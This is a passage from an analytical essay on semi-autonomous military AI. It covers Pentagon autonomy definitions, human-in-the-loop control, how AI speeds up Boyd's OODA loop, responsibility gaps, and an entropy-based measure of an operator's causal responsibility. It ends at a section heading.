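# Semi-Autonomous Military AI: Decision Speed, Human Responsibility and the Question of Machine Agency

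## What semi-autonomous military systems are, and what it means to expect something of them

Semi-autonomous military systems are weapons and software that do part of the work of finding, choosing and striking a target and leave the rest to a person. Armed forces have used such systems for decades, such as homing missiles, and have recently added artificial intelligence that recognises objects in camera images, sorts intelligence and proposes targets. Sometimes these systems do harm that nobody wanted. People can then correct the machine as a faulty device, blame it as they would blame a wrongdoer, or look for a person who must answer for the harm. Which response is appropriate depends largely on which actions one attributes to the machine and which to the person.

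### The Pentagon's definitions

Most of the debate uses definitions from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can select targets and engage them with no more input from an operator. Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected.

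A semi-autonomous weapon may detect and track possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target at the end. The operator must still decide which targets to engage. A missile that locks on only after launch also qualifies, although nobody can be certain what its seeker will find. The department relies on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on.

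The directive is harder to apply to target groups. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, a commentary of July 2026, describes an awkward case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not settle whether a person has still selected the targets if the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one.

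Neither definition mentions artificial intelligence. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and attack radar emitters from the early 1990s, was arguably autonomous by this test, as Just Security points out. A weapon's class also depends on how it is operated, not just on its hardware. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but an operator still makes the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. This makes it a semi-autonomous weapon, though the same drone would be autonomous if it were allowed to attack without that decision.

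The department uses the word "automated" but does not define it. In ordinary engineering usage, an automated system gives fixed responses to conditions its designers specified in advance, while an autonomous one has more latitude in how it reaches a goal. The boundary is not sharp, and some scholars would rather not use "autonomous" at all. Spreen (2023), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, prefers "artificial intelligence automation" because "autonomy" can lead people to imagine a being with its own will when there is only a constructed and programmed system. Bareis and Bächle, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, likewise think "autonomous" shapes what people take these machines to be more than it describes them.

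Decision support systems are a separate category because they do not fire weapons. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe them as model-based platforms that process data to assist decision-makers, and trace them back to the 1970s. Early versions used hand-built decision trees. Developers now train them on large datasets to identify tanks in live video, draft briefings or rank possible courses of action. They contribute to every stage of John Boyd's decision loop (observing, orienting, deciding and acting) except the last.

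The 2023 text may soon be replaced. The department issued the first version in 2012. Its definition of an autonomous weapon, as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), used "human operator" where the current one uses "operator". The difference matters less than it may seem to, since the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. The 2023 revision was still the latest in June 2026, when NOTUS published *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That month the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update and required annual reviews after that. The deadline fell around September 3. There seems to have been no public report of a new text since then, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it.

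The definition of "fully autonomous" also matters for companies. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026, after it rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The definition determines which uses the company was refusing to allow.

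### In, on and out of the loop

Outside the directive, people mostly describe human control in terms of a loop. A human is *in* the loop when the machine cannot engage a target until a person has chosen or approved it. A human is *on* the loop when the machine selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of* the loop when nobody can intervene after activation. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the directive's semi-autonomous class, and "on the loop" to what the department calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Operator-supervised weapons still count as autonomous, even though a person can stop them, because the machine selects the targets.

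CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 directive does not contain it either. The department requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that does not oblige anyone to control a weapon continuously.

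The phrase has since appeared in the unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026, which Bloomberg journalists read and described in a report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine calls current practice "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and envisages later systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But a human can initiate an action without selecting a target, for example by launching a drone to search a valley for anything that looks like a tank. An assurance that a human is in the loop therefore means little unless we know what the human does.

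### Three cases

Suppose software sifts intercepted messages and drone footage and produces a list of proposed targets, and an officer approves it. The directive covers only weapon systems, so neither it nor its rule that interfaces must let operators make informed decisions applies to the software. The guided bomb then used against a target may well be a semi-autonomous weapon, since a person selected the target. The officer is in the loop in the usual sense, but the definition requires only that she made the selection. She may have spent an hour or a few seconds on each target, and she may have had no way to find out why the software proposed it. Some firms want to go further. Scale AI describes an "agentic warfare" in which software would plan, test and execute actions in several steps. According to Just Security, it is unclear where that would fall in the Pentagon's scheme.

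When several missiles attack a warship at once, its defence system detects them, picks which to intercept and fires, while an operator watches a console and can break off the engagement. This is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, with the human "on the loop". The department requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Neither approval is needed for a supervised system that defends a crewed ship or a staffed base against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided that it engages materiel and not people. The department defines operator-supervised weapons by the operator's ability to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, but classifying a system this way does not establish that a given operator can do so in an attack that lasts seconds.

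The drones are the hardest of the three. Ayeza Areej, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad, summarises two reports from the war in Ukraine in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. A report of June 10, 2026 claimed that ten AI-steered Ukrainian "Terminator" drones had found and struck targets with no human in the loop. The Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said the drones had lost their communications link and relied on onboard AI. They reportedly killed Russian soldiers. In July a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. The wreck held an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna, so Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous.

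Both accounts are second-hand and lack independent confirmation. The June claim comes from a drone developer, and Just Security remarks that defence firms tend to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. The July claim is inferred from a missing antenna, but antennas can break off in a crash, and a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable does not need one for its control link.

Even if both drones flew without a link, they were not necessarily autonomous weapons. The directive classifies a weapon by who selected the target, and an operator can select one before the link is lost. Wood and colleagues discuss "last mile targeting", in which AI takes over a drone that has lost contact with its operator. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups and the drones could carry on after losing the signal. If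 the June drones targeted soldiers whom an operator had already selected, they were semi-autonomous. If they searched an area for any Russian soldier, they were autonomous, because "any hostile soldier" is a class and not a specific group. The Zaporizhzhia drone may have flown to coordinates that someone had entered. Launch orders or the recovered software could show how the targets were selected, but Areej reports neither.

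A similar dispute has continued since 2021, when a UN report on Libya described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that engaged convoys and retreating fighters without a data link. Some analysts called the drones fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Before the 2026 reports, Bareis and Bächle held that weapons completely beyond human control were largely a conceptual possibility. Those reports give some reason to doubt that this is still true, but they do not refute it.

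### Learning from a failure, or holding on

However a weapon is classified, people still have to decide how to respond when it kills the wrong person. In *Rechtssoziologie* (1972), his sociology of law, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann sorted expectations by what people do when events disappoint them. People learn from the disappointment and revise a cognitive expectation, but they keep a normative one and treat the breach as what went wrong. Engineers respond in the first way when they recalibrate a sensor that misreads a civilian, and prosecutors respond in the second when they try a soldier who shoots one.

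The two responses differ in whether people keep the expectation after it is disappointed, not in how likely the disappointment was. An army may know from long experience that some of its soldiers will shoot civilians, but it does not lower its standard. Luhmann described norms as expectations that people maintain even when the facts contradict them. The trial publicly reaffirms the expectation, whatever else the army learns from the case. When the sensor fails, engineers correct their belief about what it can do, and nobody feels that the sensor escaped a punishment it deserved.

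Comparing a soldier who fired with a sensor that only misread is a little unfair. A closer comparison is a soldier who honestly mistakes a farmer's tool for a rifle. A court may well clear him, but investigators will still ask whether he took the care he owed. If he did, they can excuse him and still expect that care of soldiers. When a sensor misreads, people ask how often it errs, in what light, and whether a different threshold would help, not whether it took the care it owed.

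A semi-autonomous weapon invites both cognitive and normative expectations, and the directive shows how they divide. The department's expectations of the weapon are cognitive. It wants proof that engineers can quickly reprogram autonomous weapons submitted for senior review, and it wants testing and design to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". No military code sets an acceptable level of unlawful shootings by soldiers. The department's expectations of the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons are normative. These people must act with appropriate care and within the law of war.

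Whether the weapon hit what the operator selected doesn't settle whether to examine the operator or the weapon, because the department's list of causes of failure includes human error and faulty human-machine interaction, as well as jamming and coding errors. Suppose the officer with the target list approves a civilian's name because the software ranked it highly. Investigators could record this as a poor interface and order a new screen, or they could ask her why she approved a name she had not checked. The new screen may be worth having either way. But an armed force that only ever orders new screens has replaced an expectation about its officers with one about its equipment, perhaps without anybody deciding to.

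People demand an answer even when a fault is purely technical. Spreen, who works with Luhmann's theory, describes a train that stops on the open track. The passengers grumble about the railway company, and they would do the same if an algorithm were driving. He argues that accountability attaches to social roles and that machine processes cannot replace it. When damage occurs, there has to be a person or organization to complain to. He also cites Luhmann's 1966 remark that automation needs no special ethics as long as the decisions are the same as they would have been by hand. That condition is hard to meet when users cannot fully predict the software's output.

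One could also hold the machine itself to a normative expectation, and so blame it. Areej rejects this in one sentence, saying that a machine cannot bear legal or moral responsibility. That may be true, but it needs an argument, and the directive's definitions do not supply one because they sort weapons by who selects the target, not by whether a weapon can owe anyone care.

### Senses of "responsible"

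The word "responsible" has several meanings that are easily confused. The officer with the target list has a duty to check the names beforehand, even if they all turn out to be right. She deserves blame afterwards only if she neglected that duty without a good excuse. If a civilian dies because the software gave her a forgery that no reasonable check would have exposed, she did her duty and it would be unfair to blame her. Legal liability depends on the rules of a legal system. A state may have to pay compensation although none of its officers was at fault, and an officer may deserve blame for carelessness that no criminal statute covers. A person or body is accountable if they must answer for errors and can face sanctions for them. The railway company is accountable even before anyone knows why the train stopped.

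In the officer's case, we at least know whom to ask. Areej imagines a weapon that keeps learning in the field and comes to mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one. Her candidates for responsibility are the commander, the operator, the weapon's developer, the engineers behind its model and the certifying authority. Each may have done their duty at the time, since the weapon that fired was in a sense no longer the one the authority had certified. Blame then seems called for, but there is no one it would be fair to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Recalibration also gets harder, because the system has changed since it was tested.

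Official texts tend to respond to this worry by declaring who is responsible. Under the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, personnel remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI capabilities. The White House memorandum, in a passage on civil liberties, keeps commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" at every level of command. Such statements can assign duties and establish who has to answer, but they cannot make it fair to blame a particular officer for a particular death. Whether blame is fair depends on what she knew about the target and the machine, and on what she could have done in the time she had.

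## How digital decision loops speed up military action

How long an officer has to check a target depends partly on how fast others work, including the enemy. Armed forces usually discuss this in terms from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who retired from the air force in 1975 and then spent years giving briefings on how people win and lose conflicts. He wrote very little prose, so his theory survives mostly as slides. Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018) collects the slides in their 1987 version, and Boyd's *Organic Design for Command and Control* (2026) reconstructs one of the briefings as he last gave it.

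### Boyd's loop

Boyd started from dogfights. A pilot whose aircraft gains and loses energy faster than the opponent's can choose when to engage and can make an attacker overshoot. Boyd concluded more generally that, to win, one should operate at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, get inside the adversary's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

Boyd thought speed gives an advantage because an opponent who is still responding to the last move cannot form an accurate picture of the current one, and so overreacts or underreacts. He gave the German attack on France in 1940 as an example. Speed is relative, so a force can gain it without hurrying. Boyd wanted commanders to compress their own time and stretch out the adversary's. A decoy or a jammed radio can slow the adversary down.

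Boyd called orientation, the step in which people make sense of what they observe, the most important part of the loop because it shapes how they observe, decide and act. People orient themselves using images of the world formed by their heritage, culture and experience and by events as they unfold. For example, two officers may watch the same footage of men loading a lorry at night. One sees a missile crew, while the other, who has served in the district, sees traders stocking a market.

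Boyd never drew his loop as the familiar circle of four arrows, according to Grant Hammond, who edited the *Discourse*. His 1995 sketch has feedback running from decision and action back to observation. It also has lines of "implicit guidance and control", which the circle leaves out, running from orientation straight to observation and to action. A practised pilot can therefore act on what he recognises without stopping for a separate decision. When there is a separate decision, Boyd treated it as a hypothesis and the action as its test.

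The loop also runs at different speeds in different parts of an army. A platoon completes it faster than a theatre command, which has more events to consider. Boyd wanted each level to keep its own pace, with junior commanders working within an aim that everyone understood. He warned that rapid action without that harmony ends in chaos.

Boyd also doubted that more equipment would fix military failures. After the evacuation of Saigon and the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, he complained, the military always asked for more sensors, computers and fusion centres, all tied into one giant system. He preferred to rely on people who had trained together and trusted each other. One of his examples was an Israeli general in 1967 who listened in on his subordinates' radio networks and so corrected an entirely false impression of the battle at a brigadier's headquarters. Armed forces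 now use Boyd's loop to justify the same kind of network he complained about.

### What machines shorten

In *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), Singapore-based military scholar Michael Raska describes what technology does at each stage of the loop. Observation speeds up because drones, satellites and radars send what they detect straight into a shared network, so nobody has to wait for a patrol to return or for a report to pass through three headquarters. But the network cannot make the observed events happen sooner. If analysts need two days of watching to learn who lives in a house, they still need two days, unless a camera has already recorded the house.

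Data fusion cuts the time people spend reconciling sources. Sam White, deputy director of the Center for Strategic Leadership at the US Army War College, gives the F-35 fighter as an example. Its software, as he describes it, combines data from its radar, the cameras around its airframe and other units into one picture on the pilot's visor (White, 2026). The pilot no longer compares several displays. When two sensors disagree, however, the software has to settle the disagreement by some rule, and a pilot who sees only the finished picture may not know that the sensors disagreed. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) cites a related point by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a system that selects what people see, without disclosing what it left out, controls the information they have to think with.

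Target recognition probably saves the most time. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to find objects in surveillance footage, turns raw sensor feeds into proposed targets faster than any analyst could, according to White. Raska writes that AI in Ukraine takes seconds to process drone footage that would take people hours. He cites no source, but the claim is plausible for searching footage. Searching is only one part of identifying a target. A classifier can label a lorry in a fraction of a second, but the label does not show whether the lorry carries rockets or flour. Owen Daniels, then a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, makes this objection in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (2021), an essay for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-affiliated body in Germany. He argues that such systems recognise images poorly outside certain conditions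 and do not infer an object's purpose from its appearance. Image recognition has improved since 2021, but it still cannot identify cargo hidden under a tarpaulin.

Planning tools help a staff move from orienting to deciding. Earlier software calculated routes or fuel, while language models can also summarise reports, draft orders and write out several courses of action for a staff to compare. White notes that predictive tools increasingly attach a confidence level to each course of action, but he gives no figures for the time they save. The most plausible saving is in drafting, where a staff that used to spend a night writing three plans for crossing a river may now have them within minutes. Somebody must still check that the bridge will carry a tank and that the fuel is where the plan places it. This may take longer than it did when the staff wrote the plan and knew where each number came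 from, because language models sometimes produce fluent but invented details. The confidence level is of limited help because a staff will carry out a given plan for a given river at most once, so it can't be tested against a record in the way that a forecaster's daily "70 percent" can.

At the last stage, networks pass on orders immediately, and automated defences fire without waiting for an order. Physical limits, such as a weapon's speed, determine the remaining delay. A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometres an hour needs half an hour to cover 400 kilometres, however quickly someone approved the launch.

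Savings of this kind make the officer's review a larger share of the cycle, even if the review itself takes no less time. Suppose a force needs 60 minutes to find and strike a target: 30 to search, 10 to identify what was found, 15 for an officer to review it and 5 to strike. Software then cuts the search and the identification to a minute each. The whole cycle now takes 22 minutes, and the officer's 15 minutes have gone from a quarter of it to about two thirds. Anyone who wants to shorten the cycle further will look first at her review.

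### Why relative speed creates pressure to delegate

If the enemy has the same software and the same 22-minute cycle, it can cut its cycle to 7 minutes by dropping its review, and complete three cycles while our side completes one. By Boyd's reasoning, our side is then always responding to a situation that has already passed. It can catch up by dropping its own review, but then neither side is ahead and nobody on either side is checking targets. Both might have preferred to keep their reviews as long as the other did too, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Johnson describes a similar worry among scholars of deterrence, who expect the perceived benefits of moving first to set off a spiral in which each state's attempt to make itself safer alarms the others.

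The argument depends on several assumptions, which do not always all hold at once. It assumes that a few minutes decide the outcome and that the review takes place during the decision loop, since a review finished beforehand adds no delay. It also assumes that the other steps take about as long on both sides, because a difference there may matter more than the review. Finally, it assumes that the review prevents too few mistakes to be worth its time. If the faster side regularly hits decoys or its own troops, it gains little from its speed.

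A warship under missile attack meets most of these conditions. If a missile flying at 300 metres a second appears 15 kilometres away, the crew has 50 seconds, and a 30-second review leaves 20 for the interception. This deadline, though, depends on the missile's speed and distance, and would be the same however long the enemy took to decide to launch. The captain can also make most of the decision beforehand by authorising the system to fire on anything that approaches at that speed.

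A command bunker that has stood in the same place for ten years meets almost none of the conditions, and a mobile missile launcher falls in between. If the launcher fires and drives off within 20 minutes, a 22-minute cycle is too slow to hit it. Removing the officer's review would cut the cycle to 7 minutes, but shortening the review to 5 minutes would also be enough, since the cycle would then take 12. The force could even keep the full review if an armed drone were close enough to strike in 2 minutes instead of 5, which would cut the cycle to 19 minutes. People who present removing the human step as the only way to gain time usually assume that no other step can be shortened.

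Commanders' beliefs about the enemy may matter more than any of this. Outsiders can't see whether an enemy officer reviewed a target, so a general who suspects that the other side has dropped its reviews can't easily check. The companies that sell autonomous systems have no reason to reassure him, and he may drop his own reviews on suspicion alone.

### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war on Iran, according to Defense One (2026), which attributed the figure to fact sheets and other statements by military units. The figure counts targets struck and does not measure decision speed, though people can easily mistake it for such a measure. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American military operations in the Middle East, dates the first strikes to 1:15 a.m. Eastern time on February 28 in *U.S. Forces Launch Operation Epic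 Fury* (2026). Sentinel Assam quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying "more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours" at a Pentagon news conference. The count comes from the American military, and none of these reports offers an independent check.

Armies split the review of targets among teams working in parallel, so the time available for each target is the number of teams divided by the rate of strikes. At 1,000 targets a day, or one about every 86 seconds, a single team would have less than a minute and a half for each. With 20 teams, each would have about 29 minutes per target, and with 100 teams, 2 hours and 24 minutes. Caine gave the rate but not the number of teams.

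Even this calculation assumes that the teams reviewed the targets on the day of the strikes, which Caine's account contradicts. He said the campaign was the result of "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against this set of targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. If the same 20 teams had worked on the list eight hours a day for 180 days, they would have had 28,800 team-hours for 1,000 targets, or almost 29 hours for each. That is sixty times as long as in the first calculation, with the same number of strikes on the same day, so the time spent reviewing each target can't be inferred from the strike rate.

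Later totals support the same conclusion. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) for the first 13 days counts about 6,000 targets, and its sheet for the first 29 days counts more than 11,000. If the first day accounts for 1,000, US forces struck roughly 420 a day over the next twelve days and about 310 a day over the sixteen after that. The daily rate probably fell because the prepared target list ran down, not because officers made decisions more slowly. Crews, munitions and weather would also have had an effect.

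Somebody has to check some targets again shortly before a strike, even if they were prepared in advance. The people inside a headquarters change from hour to hour, and the first day's targets included ships and submarines, which move. To know whether machines were reducing the time people had to decide, one would have to measure how long US forces took to approve the targets they found during the campaign, starting from first detection, and how much of that time a person spent checking. One cannot work out either figure from a count of strikes, nor how much of the work software did.

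### Hyperwar and the super OODA loop

In 2017, John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, founder of the AI company SparkCognition, popularised the word "hyperwar" for a kind of conflict they expected, in which human decisions are almost entirely absent from the loop and each side responds to the other almost instantly. American Security Project's *Hyperwar* quotes their definition and predicts that machines will take over tactical decisions, while people will keep the strategic ones and have more time for them. It also concedes that the technology had a long way to go, because the systems of the time struggled to tell combatants apart in the confusion of battle.

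Raska's "super OODA loop" is a forecast for the next two decades. He expects sensors that anticipate an enemy's moves, software that adapts as enemy tactics change, and systems that intercept hypersonic missiles under protocols people have set in advance, without human approval at the time. He also imagines squadrons of uncrewed combat aircraft that manoeuvre before an enemy can react. He takes the dangers seriously, including false data planted by an adversary and the question of who answers for unintended casualties. But he predicts that the entire loop will speed up, while his evidence comes from drones that find targets faster. Target-finding could keep getting faster for years without the whole loop accelerating as he predicts, because computers most speed up the steps that most resemble searching and sorting.

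Daniels thinks it is misleading to talk of outpacing the adversary's loop, because this assumes that the adversary goes through the same steps with similar information, which may be false. Sometimes it is also better to wait than to act quickly. An air-defence crew that switches on its radar the moment it detects an aircraft gives away its position, whereas one that waits until the aircraft is in range may bring it down. Daniels warns that a force can go through its own loop so fast that it loses track of what the enemy is doing. He would rather commanders asked whether they had acted at the moment of greatest advantage.

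Daniels also doubts that the loop scales up. Boyd developed it for two pilots with similar aircraft and a few things to watch. A modern campaign links many people working at different speeds, and a false report passed on by one of them quickly reaches the rest before anyone has questioned it. Daniels cites a 2020 wargame by the research organisation RAND, in which machine-speed decisions led to quicker escalation and the machines were worse than people at responding to signals meant to calm things down. One wargame shows that this can happen, but not how often it would. Its machines also predate today's models, which might read such signals better.

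James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, argues that armed forces have taken the speed from Boyd's theory and dropped orientation, the part that explains why speed works. Machine learning finds patterns in past cases, but war keeps producing cases without close precedents, in which someone has to work out what the enemy is trying to do from a few odd facts. People do this by reasoning to the best explanation, drawing on experience and a sense of the political stakes. Johnson concludes that AI cannot reliably complement human judgement in command, let alone replace it, and that the spread of AI makes human involvement more important at every level.

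Johnson also rejects the division of labour that the American Security Project proposes. A strike by a small unit can start a crisis between governments, so handing tactical decisions to machines can affect strategy too. The US Marine general Charles Krulak coined the phrase "strategic corporal" for junior leaders whose choices can have such consequences. Johnson fears that AI will weaken these leaders in two ways. Pressure for speed gives them more data than they can judge and may lead them to defer to the software. Generals who can follow the fighting in detail on a screen are also tempted to run the battle themselves, and Johnson calls them "tactical generals". Either way, an army loses mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. Losing it could slow the army down, because subordinates who understand the aim don't have to wait for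 instructions.

Two of Johnson's cases show how much depends on how people interpret a machine's output. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov refused to trust an automated warning of a missile attack, which had been triggered by light reflecting off clouds. In 2003 an American Patriot air-defence system mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy. Its operators either did not doubt the identification or did not act on their doubts in time, and an F-18 pilot died. Both systems had people in the loop, so the cases support Johnson's claim that human orientation matters and suggest that having a person present is not enough.

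Parts of his argument are now dated. In 2022 he could describe military AI as a set of narrow, static algorithms and say that machines lack the kind of inference needed in novel situations. Language models can now draw at least some such inferences, so a sweeping claim about what machines cannot do looks harder to defend. His point about data holds up better, because there are no records of nuclear wars to train on, and an enemy who knows what a system has learned will try to do something else. Better models also don't weaken his claim that small decisions have large political effects. If anything, commanders will let a system they trust more make more of those decisions.

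### Acting on a threshold

In War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, White proposes a way to live with this acceleration. He describes a change in three stages. First, software merges observing and orienting into immediate recognition, as on the F-35 pilot's visor. In the second stage, it begins to anticipate events. AI pilots in X-62A test aircraft have positioned themselves ahead of a human opponent's manoeuvres, and drone swarms in Ukraine reassign roles among themselves in anticipation of jamming. In the last stage, which White calls "predict-act", there is no separate decision. The system predicts one outcome, assigns it a confidence score, and acts if the score exceeds a threshold someone set beforehand.

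Many systems, including weather models, produce confidence scores, but predict-act is new in that no person makes a decision between the score and the action. White finds that this model is already used in ship and base defences such as Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome, which predict where an incoming missile will be and can fire on it automatically, and in Ukrainian drones that finish an attack on their own when jamming cuts the link. The drones may only be completing an attack on a target that an operator selected. A system that selects and strikes any target scoring above a threshold is autonomous, even though a person set the threshold.

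White wants commanders to set the threshold according to the situation: close to certainty in a tense crisis short of war, lower when a base is under heavy attack. He gives no formula, but one follows from elementary decision theory. Let F be the harm from striking something harmless, M the harm from failing to strike a real threat, and p the probability that the threat is real. The expected harm is (1 − p)F from striking and pM from holding fire, so striking is the better choice when p is greater than F/(F + M). The threshold is 10 percent if a missile that gets through is nine times as bad as a wasted interceptor, and 99 percent if hitting a neutral ship would be 99 times as bad as letting a hostile one pass.

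The formula works only if a system that reports 99 percent confidence is right 99 times in 100. Even then, a force that strikes 1,000 times at that score should expect about ten mistakes. Engineers can check the scores against past data, but an enemy can change the conditions afterwards. White himself points out that adversaries can fool neural networks with planted signals, and that models trained on history cannot recognize unprecedented events. Such errors occur in clusters, because a trick that works on one sensor will probably work on every sensor of the same type at the same time, and all of them will report high confidence.

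White worries more about two such systems facing each other. He compares them to the trading algorithms that he blames for the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, when the stock market lost roughly a trillion dollars within minutes. Between nuclear powers, a faulty sensor could trigger one side's automatic response, which would trigger the other's, before any leader knew there was a crisis. If anything, the comparison understates the danger, because exchanges cancelled some of the trades afterwards and nobody can cancel a missile strike. White's remedies include circuit-breakers that alert commanders to possible deception, and defaults under which an uncertain system holds fire or takes a defensive posture. He would also have special teams try to fool their own side's systems, and have staffs reconstruct the reasoning behind machine-made plans at random intervals so that they do not forget how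 to do it.

These are sensible precautions, but they are hard to reconcile with his account of why armies adopt predict-act at all. If the other side's speed forces a commander to remove the human decision, it will also push him to lower the threshold and shorten the pause that a circuit-breaker imposes. Both sides then face the same prisoner's dilemma over how to set these limits as they did over whether to keep the human decision. In a comment beneath the article, a reader argues that pattern-recognition software improves observation but may bypass orientation altogether, because its confidence reflects labels and assumptions that people chose months or years before the fighting.

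Suppose a system does well in tests, and in January a commander sets it to attack boats approaching a naval base if their threat score is 95 percent or higher. In June the local fishing fleet changes its routes, as it does every summer, and the system scores a fishing boat at 96 percent and sinks it without anyone deciding to attack that boat. Engineers can and should retrain the system on summer traffic. Whether the commander is at fault depends on what he could have found out in January about that traffic. Investigators would ask a different question of an officer who had looked at the boat and approved the strike.

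## What the human adds when the machine sets the pace

When an officer approves a strike, the log records her approval but not whether she used her own judgment. Suppose two officers receive the same 100 proposed targets, and the log shows that each approved 98. One compared every proposal with a recent photograph and rejected two because the photographs showed a clinic and an empty field. The other approved proposals without checking them and rejected two only because their files would not open.

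We can tell the two officers apart by asking what each would have done if the software had been wrong about one more target. The first would probably have noticed, because her answer depended on what she saw. The second would have approved it. An approval is a decision when the officer could have refused and her answer depended on facts about the target that she could check. Otherwise she only confirms the machine's output, even if regulations give her the final say. Most real reviewers fall somewhere between these two, which raises the question of whether anyone can measure how much a reviewer adds.

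### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), engineers at Tel Aviv University, propose such a measure in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They call the quantity "causal responsibility", meaning how much a person contributes to what a human and a machine do together. It is separate from whether the person had a duty or deserves blame.

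The measure uses entropy, which expresses how uncertain an outcome is. If X can take several values x, each with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has about 0.47 bits, and one that always lands heads has none. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once we know Y. Douer and Meyer define the human share as

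Resp(Z) = H(Z | the automation's variables) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken, and the automation's variables are everything the machine measured, inferred and recommended. The human share is 0 if these variables predict the action perfectly and 1 if they give no information about it. The model attributes all the remaining uncertainty to the human because it assumes no other source of noise inside the system.

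When there are only two options and the operator has the last word, the formula becomes H(X|Y)/H(X), where Y is the machine's recommendation and X is the operator's choice. Suppose the software recommends striking half the objects it examines and sparing the other half, and the operator departs from it equally often in both directions. She then strikes half the objects overall, so H(X) is 1 bit and her share equals the entropy of her departures. If she departs with probability d, her share is

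−d log₂ d − (1 − d) log₂(1 − d)

For an operator who departs 20 percent of the time, this gives 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32, or about 0.72. The result falls to 0.29 at 5 percent and 0.08 at 1 percent.

These scores are higher than the departure rates because entropy measures how hard the operator is to predict. If an operator overrules the machine in one case out of five, we can't be sure in any case what she will do. An operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends scores 0, because we can predict her decision from the recommendation.

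An operator who ignores the recommendation and tosses a fair coin for each object scores 1, the highest possible value, because her choices are independent of the machine. In a purely causal sense this is correct, since her coin settled which objects were struck. But she exercised no judgement. The formula measures independence from the machine, which a person can have without knowing anything about the target.

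When they apply the measure to weapons, Douer and Meyer avoid this problem by assuming a rational operator. She maximises the expected payoff, knows how reliable the machine is, and has information of her own that is uncorrelated with the machine's. She departs from a recommendation only when her own information outweighs it, so she would never decide by tossing a coin, and a high score does show that she has something to add. The general formula does not assume a rational operator, so an army that calculated scores from its own logs would also have to find out whether its officers were usually right when they overruled the software.

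The cases to be counted would also have to be chosen carefully. Suppose software screens 100,000 people and nominates 1,000 as targets, and an officer approves 990 of these. If we count only the nominations, the recommendation is the same every time and doesn't help predict which ten she will reject, so she scores 1. If we count all 100,000 people, the recommendation predicts almost every outcome and she scores about 0.01. The second count is closer to Douer and Meyer's example, in which the operator can also engage objects that the machine has passed over. An officer who sees only the nominations cannot do this, and leaving out the other 99,000 people hides how much the software has already determined.

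### Better machines leave less to add

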